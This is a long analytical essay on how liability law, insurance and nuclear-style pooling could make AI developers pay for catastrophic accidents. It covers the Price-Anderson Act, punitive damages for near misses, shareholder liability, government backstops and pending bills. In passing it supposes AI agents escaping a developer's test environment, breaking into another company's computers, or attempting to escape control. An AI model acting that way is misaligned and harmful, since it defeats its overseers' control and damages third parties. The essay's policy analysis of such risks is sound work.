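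The political reaction could matter more than any of these effects, but it might begin soon after the accident, years before a final judgment. Three Mile Island led to stricter regulation, which slowed the expansion of American nuclear power, and led operators to create a joint inspection body and a mutual insurer. Trout expects that a comparable AI accident could set back the whole industry, and notes that a government is less likely to rescue an industry it is restricting. The comparison has limits, because a government can block new reactors without shutting down existing ones, whereas restricting AI models would take away services that hundreds of millions of people already use. A judgment could still revive public anger, especially if the developer went bankrupt and left victims unpaid.

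### Damages and injunctions

An injunction can make a developer stop the conduct, while a developer that only pays damages can continue and risk paying again. Suppose a court bars the invented developer from selling its newest model, which brings in $50 billion a year, for six months. The developer loses $25 billion of revenue, five times the smallest award, and some customers may not come back.

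A developer that can't pay the damages it owes can still obey an order to switch off a model. Filing for bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a government agency from seeking such an order to end a dangerous practice.

An injunction against one company may not slow the sector, because customers can move to a rival's model. An order or ruling about a practice that every developer relies on would have a much wider effect. Copyright law, for example, allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether a model's weights count as a copy of the works used to train it is disputed. If courts decided that they did, a copyright owner could ask for the weights to be destroyed. If a court ordered this, no new owner could keep the model in use.

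Judges also run a greater risk of error with injunctions. A judge may not know which technical change would remove the danger, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate its difficulty. An excessive award moves money from shareholders to claimants, but an overly broad injunction can also deprive the public of useful services.

### Would development slow, concentrate or move?

Development could become slower and more careful if developers had enough to lose, precautions reduced what they expected to pay, and rivals faced the same liability. A $50 billion award based on a ruling that applied to every developer would best fit these conditions. A developer might then test a model for three more months because its competitors were doing the same. This prediction would look wrong if, two years after such a ruling, developers were testing new models no longer than before and their systems were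 causing as many accidents for the same amount of use. New contract terms and warnings alone would not be enough to support it. The slowdown might also affect products more than research. Medical device companies responded to lawsuits by introducing fewer products, but did not slow their patenting.

A second possibility is that development becomes concentrated in large groups that can pay for accidents themselves. A $50 billion award would cost Alphabet about 1.4% of its November market value, but it would bankrupt a developer worth $30 billion. Business customers might therefore prefer a supplier that could pay if something went wrong, and large groups could buy the weights and hire the staff of companies that failed. This assumes that competition authorities allow the purchases and that the groups stay in the market. The groups might leave because they have more to lose. DuPont was large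 enough to defend itself in court, yet it stopped selling materials for implants. Evidence against concentration would include stand-alone developers raising money on the same terms as before, or groups moving their AI work into separately financed companies.

Work could also move to companies with little money or to other countries. Customers would then have to accept suppliers that could not compensate them or anyone else, and those suppliers would need capable models. A company with few assets can't spend $70 billion a year on computing, but it can build a product on weights that another developer has published, so the move is more likely for risky uses of AI than for training the largest models. After Texas tightened its rules for oil producers, most of the output that small firms lost went to larger companies with better environmental records. This suggests that heavier liability need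 not favour small firms if the law also makes them show that they can pay.

American courts could often still hear claims against a developer that moved abroad but kept selling its services to Americans. But claimants would struggle to collect from a company with no American property, and many foreign courts refuse to enforce punitive damages. Governments can also compete for the industry, and CSIS reports that China has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier to buy. The prediction that work will move would be wrong if the largest training projects stayed with well-funded American companies after the judgment, and if thinly funded and foreign suppliers gained no customers for riskier uses.

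If investors blame the legal risk of AI in general for a $50 billion award, the most likely result seems to be concentration, because it requires only that large groups can raise money more easily than their rivals. If they blame one company's conduct, its rivals might take its customers. Whether an award was $50 billion or $500 billion, it would affect other developers mainly through its legal basis. A ruling in a $5 billion case could therefore affect them more than a $500 billion award for one company's recklessness.

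### Smaller and earlier awards

For owners with limited assets, frequent smaller awards may deter better than a rare, ruinous award with the same average cost. A 1% yearly chance of a $500 billion award and a 50% yearly chance of a $10 billion award both average $5 billion a year. But owners with $150 billion at stake can lose no more than that, so the first risk costs them an average of only $1.5 billion a year. The difference disappears if the owners have $500 billion or more to lose.

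Delay weakens deterrence too. For investors who want a 15% return, a $10 billion payment costs $8.7 billion today if it is due next year, but about $3.3 billion if it is due in eight years, by which time the managers who took the risk may have left. Developers also learn from early awards which precautions courts expect, insurers gain a record of losses, and the awards are small enough for victims to collect in full.

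The nuclear industry offers some support. From 1975, American operators had to contribute to the cost of any serious accident at another company's plant, but only after it happened. Trout observes that the operators did not set up an effective joint safety body until after the Three Mile Island accident, by which time they had also begun paying premiums in advance. The accident may have changed their behaviour more than the premiums did.

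Smaller awards work only if the precautions they encourage also prevent disasters. An award over a chatbot's conversations with a suicidal user might lead to better crisis safeguards, but these would do nothing to stop an attack on a power grid. An award over an AI agent that broke into another company's computers would be more useful, because better containment could prevent both minor and catastrophic intrusions. Yet negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial losses, so courts may be least able to make early awards in the cases where they would be most useful. A developer may also treat a small award as an ordinary business expense, as Sony accused Anthropic of doing. A developer has little financial reason to take a precaution that costs more than the award, unless it expects many more awards like it.

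## Which rules would change who bears a catastrophic loss?

A law can't make a developer pay more than it owns, but it can bring in other payers, such as insurers, rival developers, shareholders or taxpayers, or collect from the developer before a catastrophe happens. Either change also affects how careful developers are and which companies can afford to enter the field.

In the earlier example, a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve a developer's 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. This would reduce society's losses by an average of $500 million a year, but the owners' losses by only $75 million, because they can lose at most $150 billion. A good rule would lead the owners to pay for the precaution, leave less of the $1 trillion of harm uncompensated, and still let useful companies enter the market.

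### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Act makes reactor owners arrange money for accident victims in advance and limits what the industry can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes where the money comes from:

1. Insurance. Each power station must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most that insurers sell.
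2. Payments from all reactor owners. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million a reactor. They owe these retrospective premiums only after an accident.
3. A surcharge. The owners may have to pay up to 5% more, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million a reactor.

The Price-Anderson Act caps the U.S. nuclear industry's liability for an accident at about $16.3 billion. *Senate Report 109-99* explains that if damages exceed that amount, Congress must "thoroughly review" the accident and decide what to do. The Act does not say where further money would come from.

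| Damage to the public | Insurer pays | Each reactor's owner pays | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $166 million | $83.7 billion |

The limit applies to each accident at each reactor. If three reactors at one site released radiation together, as at Fukushima, the limit would total $47.8 billion. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Fukushima caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public.

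Victims could also wait years for the money. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so paying the full $158 million would take more than six years. At 5% interest, the promised $15 billion would be worth about $12.6 billion on the day of the accident. Earth Track, a critic of the Act, adds that the pool shrinks as reactors close.

In return for the limit, reactor owners accept all liability for an accident and must waive most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Victims therefore don't have to prove whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They also settled a class action over economic losses, which ordinary negligence law often excludes. The Nuclear Regulatory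 Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total at about $71 million, including legal costs, out of the $140 million the insurers had available. No American accident has yet cost enough to require payments from other owners, so that part of the system is untested.

Sharing the cost weakens each owner's financial reason to prevent an accident. The owner of one reactor pays only about 1% of the damage between $500 million and the limit, whether the accident happens at its own plant or someone else's. But the other owners pay the remaining 99%, which gives them a reason to police that owner's safety. Trout reports that the industry's inspection body once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by telling the utility's board and the regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. An owner could also lose its own plant in an accident, and federal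 inspectors can shut the plant down, so the safety record of American reactors is weak evidence of the effect of the liability rules alone.

### How large is the subsidy?

The liability cap subsidises nuclear power because owners don't have to insure the harm above it. The subsidy is worth the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for the cover the law requires. Nobody sells full cover, so economists have to estimate its price.

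Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, started with the premiums that owners paid for their first $160 million of cover and the regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve to infer how likely losses between those two levels were, and estimated a subsidy of $60 million a year for each reactor before 1982. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes replied in a 1998 comment with the same title that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

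The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* instead used engineers' estimates of accident risk and arrived at about $600,000 per reactor per year in 2008, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The published calculation is hard to follow because it gives a $500 billion accident a 3-in-100-million chance each year, which produces an average annual cost of only $15,000. The Budget Office warns that its figure is imprecise, but says that even a tenfold increase would add only about 1% to the cost of nuclear electricity.

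For 95 reactors, the total would be $57 million a year at $600,000 each, or $5.7 billion at $60 million each. Heyes, in the magazine Regulation (2002), distrusts both academic estimates, one of which is his own. Their method assumes insurers know the true risk and reveal it in their prices, but he thinks insurers know as little about it as everyone else.

### A nuclear-style system for AI

Trout proposed in 2024 that developers should face strict, exclusive and capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A law could define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the involvement of critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. The developer would have to carry insurance, and nobody else would be liable.

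Exclusive liability makes insurance cheaper because insurers don't each have to set aside capital for the same accident. But a business that uses a model carelessly pays nothing. Trout expects businesses that use models to have less control over accidents as the models become more autonomous. That is plausible for an AI agent that escapes from its developer's test environment, but less so for a factory that connects a model to its machinery without an off switch.

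Heyes's objection to the nuclear cap applies here too. He writes that if the government paid his car insurance, it would be subsidising him whether or not he crashed. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap set well above that limit, together with compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off than they are now.

That reply has weakened as developers have become more valuable. A cap at the $200 billion that Trout mentions could protect up to $900 billion of the $1.1 trillion that Anthropic's owners have at stake. If the business kept its value after an accident, the precaution in the example would save the owners $500 million a year without the cap but only $100 million with it, so they would stop paying for it. The cap would matter much less if the accident destroyed most of the company's value anyway.

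Compulsory insurance could not cover losses up to a $200 billion cap either, since private insurers could probably cover a single developer for $20 billion at most. The developers themselves would have to pay the rest, as reactor owners do. Suppose five developers each had to carry $2 billion of insurance and contribute up to $50 billion after an accident at any of them. The table compares this arrangement with today's rules, assuming that the developer at fault could pay $150 billion and has no insurance today.

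| Harm | Developer at fault pays today | Unpaid today | Insurer pays under the pool | Each developer pays under the pool | Unpaid under the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | Nothing | $2 billion | $19.6 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $150 billion | $850 billion | $2 billion | $50 billion | $748 billion |

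Victims of the $1 trillion accident receive $252 billion instead of $150 billion. But the developer at fault saves only $25 million a year by taking the precaution, down from $75 million. Its four rivals together save $100 million, so they have a reason to inspect its work. All five together save $125 million, less than the precaution's $200 million price, so they would still not insist on it for financial reasons alone.

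A pool of five AI developers would also be more fragile than one made up of the owners of 95 reactors. Inspectors from a rival might learn trade secrets, and an accident that frightened investors could reduce the value of all five companies just as their payments came due. A newcomer without $50 billion could not join on equal terms. Price-Anderson makes it easier for small reactors to enter by requiring at most $74 million of insurance, with the federal government paying for damage above that up to $560 million. That approach would be risky for AI, because a small company with a sufficiently capable model could cause as much harm as a large one.

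The nuclear industry needed the liability cap to attract investment in the 1950s, and Heyes notes that Congress expected to need it for only ten years. It now runs until the end of 2065. Frontier developers have a weaker case for a cap because they have already raised hundreds of billions of dollars without one.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked causing more harm than it could pay for, a court would add punitive damages for that risk. The aim, he writes in his post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay damages about equal to the harm they expect to cause.

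In the example, $850 billion of the $1 trillion would go unpaid, which is an expected loss of $850 million a year. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a small accident with $100 million of harm. A court could make up for the unpaid expected loss by adding $8.5 billion to the compensation for each small accident. If the $200 million precaution halved the chance of both accidents, it would now save the owners an expected $505 million a year, so they would buy it. The developer could also afford this award, whereas it could not afford full compensation for the catastrophe.

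This works only if preventing small accidents also prevents large ones. A developer might find a cheap way to stop the small accident without reducing the larger danger. That would save the developer up to $860 million a year but save society only $10 million, and it would remove the warning that the small accident provides. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem. He wants the formula to give heavy weight to how much reducing the risk of the smaller accident also reduces the risk of the catastrophe. If courts could measure this, a developer would gain little by preventing only the smaller accident. He also concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability does not deal well with catastrophes that give no warning.

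Proof would be difficult even after a warning. The court would have to estimate the chance of an event that had never happened. If experts' estimates ranged from 0.01% to 1% a year, the award in the example could be from $850 million to $85 billion. Safety researchers might narrow that range, but two juries could still reach very different figures for similar accidents.

Fairness is a further obstacle. Courts normally punish a defendant only for malice or recklessness. A punitive award of $8.5 billion for $100 million of harm would also be 85 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court rarely allows a ratio above nine to one. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's proposal goes further by charging for harm that nobody has yet suffered. A legislature could avoid some of these problems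 by making the extra payment a fee owed to the state, which would also avoid giving one claimant a windfall.

Besides punitive damages, Weil's framework includes strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026). These measures may be hard to combine, since several states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators act.

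### Minimum capital and liable shareholders

A minimum capital rule would require a developer to keep a certain sum available for victims. The money would help them only if the developer held it separately from its other assets, so that lenders and computing suppliers could not claim it. Shavell warned that such rules can also keep companies out of the market when their work is worth doing.

Requiring more capital is an expensive way to make owners careful. In the example, they buy the precaution only when they have at least $400 billion at stake, which is $250 billion more than the $150 billion they can already lose. Even if tying up the extra money cost investors only 2% a year, that would be $5 billion a year, compared with the precaution's net benefit to society of $300 million. A smaller requirement could still be worthwhile to guarantee that victims of more ordinary accidents get paid.

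Another approach is to let victims claim from shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, defend a rule they first proposed in 1991. Shareholders would owe any tort damages above the company's net worth, each in proportion to their holding. If the developer in the example had Anthropic's shareholders and left $850 billion unpaid, Amazon would owe about $125 billion for its 14.7% stake. A saver who had bought $10,000 of shares at the flotation price would owe about $7,700.

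This rule makes owners consider the full harm again. The precaution saves them $500 million a year, so they want the company to buy it. The rule need not stop development, because the expected cost of the accident is $1 billion a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's market value. Investors who thought an accident more likely would pay less for the shares, so a dangerous company would find it harder to raise money than a safe one.

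Collecting the money would be much harder. Joseph Grundfest argued that shares would move to investors whom American courts cannot reach or who have little to lose. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that procedural rules would stop individual states from enforcing the rule, though Congress could adopt it. Investors could also lend instead of buying shares. Amazon already holds convertible notes in Anthropic, and could put off converting them until it thought the danger had passed. Legislators or courts would have to decide whether such notes counted as shares.

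In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki objects that victims would need thousands of lawsuits to collect from every shareholder. He would instead hold liable the people who controlled the company when the wrongful act took place. At Anthropic that might mean the seven founders, who cast most of the votes. They could not pay for a $1 trillion accident, and most of their wealth would disappear with the company. But they would have a strong personal reason to avoid one, and could not escape liability by selling their shares after the wrongful act.

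### A government backstop

A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above a stated amount. After insurers stopped selling affordable terrorism cover following the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a backstop in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant policies, and the government pays 80% of the rest. The government can pay only once the industry's losses pass $200 million, and neither the government nor the insurers have to pay for losses above $100 billion in a year.

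For example, an insurer with $10 billion of premiums and $12 billion of terrorism claims would pay the first $2 billion and a fifth of the remaining $10 billion, for a total of $4 billion. The government would pay the other $8 billion. It charges nothing in advance but can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

A similar scheme could keep AI cover available to businesses after a major accident. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew. They point to the halt in construction and the grounding of aircraft when terrorism cover disappeared in 2001. Their estimate is speculative, and many of them work for companies that would sell the insurance. The Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have already asked the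 federal government for a backstop.

Free protection is riskier for AI than for terrorism, because a developer chooses how thoroughly to test its models, while the owner of an office block can do little to prevent an attack. Trout thinks government compensation funds create the worst incentives of any kind of insurance, and cites the American oil spill fund. The fund's main income is a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

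The government could instead charge each developer for the risk it creates. In the example, the charge would be $850 million a year for the $850 billion that the developer could not pay. If the government halved the charge for developers that took the precaution, the owners would save $425 million a year on top of the $75 million they already save, so they would buy the precaution. Taxpayers would still have to pay $850 billion after an accident. The government would also have to know how dangerous each developer was, and it has no better data on AI catastrophes than insurers have.

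### Would insurers make developers safer?

An insurer can charge less for safer practices, inspect a developer's work, and refuse cover if the developer ignores its advice. Trout argued in 2025 that insurers are most likely to improve safety when they cover catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. He also thinks they need a clear, strict liability rule. Under negligence, an insurer can reduce claims without preventing any accidents, by helping a developer appear careful or even encouraging it to keep fewer records.

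He contrasts two ways of making insurance compulsory.

| | Design that Trout rejects | Design that he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and business users | A few frontier developers |
| Risks | Many kinds, including small accidents | Named catastrophes, with few exclusions |
| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Own captive allowed | Yes | No |
| Likely insurer | Several competing companies | One specialist, ideally owned by the developers |

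A specialist insurer could afford nuclear-style inspections of AI developers. The only insurer of American reactors' liability to the public employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium based on their findings. When insurers compete, though, one can pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a rival. Trout would not allow a developer to replace outside insurance with its own reserves or a captive (an insurer it owns), because nobody independent would then check the developer's work.

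A $2 billion policy would be expensive and would still cover very little of the possible harm. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. A nuclear power station with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.2% of the limit. Trout would therefore press developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurers share the risk if the developers did not.

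The insurer's limited stake also gives it less reason to prevent the worst accidents. If it can lose only $2 billion, halving the 0.1% annual chance of a $1 trillion accident saves it just $1 million a year, so it could not offer a large enough discount to make a $200 million precaution worthwhile for the developer. It could still make the precaution a condition of cover, since the developer would pay for it, and a developer that had to insure with that company could not go elsewhere. The safety benefit would then come from the insurer's power to refuse cover, which developers that owned a mutual might be reluctant to let it use.

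The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can do the job at all. According to Trout's reply to them, they base their case on cyber insurance. Cyber insurers have struggled to tell which companies have good security, and often set prices by rough measures such as size and industry. Most still exclude catastrophes or offer low limits. Some have found it cheaper to manage the legal consequences of a breach than to prevent it. AI changes faster than older software, and most of the people who understand it work for the developers.

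Trout accepts that pricing will be crude but thinks it could still discourage companies from deploying models too widely. He notes that cyber insurers have made customers adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and that these insurers stayed profitable through several large attacks. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. But an insurer can make money by charging enough and excluding the worst losses, so profits don't show that it has made anyone safer. The fall in leaks after Michigan made private fuel-tank insurance compulsory is better evidence that insurance can improve safety, but fuel tanks were a well-understood technology with thousands of past accidents.

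AI insurers are trying to produce evidence before they have many claims. The Hindustan Times reports that they often use simulations to test how likely a model is to make errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, has published a standard for AI agents, and companies can have outsiders audit their systems against it. Trout and colleagues compare such work to that of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity. They recommend repeated testing, including deliberate attacks on a system, and monitoring through the model's developer.

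These checks suit a business that uses AI agents better than a company training a new frontier model. A simulation can measure how often a customer-service agent gives a wrong refund, but passing a test is weaker evidence that a model won't make a rare attempt to escape control. Many insurers may not be doing even the simpler checks. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's of London underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

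### Proposals in Congress and the states

One federal bill would expand AI developers' liability, while another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. It would also stop developers from using contracts to escape that liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the models work. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027.

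The AI LEAD Act would increase what developers owe but would not require them to insure or hold capital. It could make them more careful about accidents whose damages they could pay, but it would not change who bears the unpaid part of a $1 trillion loss. The RISE Act would leave more of the loss with professionals and their insurers. Professionals might then choose safer models, as doctors facing malpractice claims bought safer devices, but this would not help people whom no professional had treated or advised.

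A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 comes closer to Weil's approach because it would make developers strictly liable for some injuries their models cause to people who were not using them. California's 2025 frontier AI law instead requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A penalty of that size matters little to a company worth $1 trillion, but the reports could help a later claimant prove what the developer knew.

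The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, might affect executives through their own insurance. According to the Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny directors' and officers' cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the accord. An executive who ignored the report might then have to pay for a shareholder lawsuit personally. This risk could make managers act on warnings, but it could also make them discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. Denying cover would bring no new money to accident victims, because these policies normally exclude injuries. Victims could even receive slightly less if the company had to pay for its executives' defence itself.
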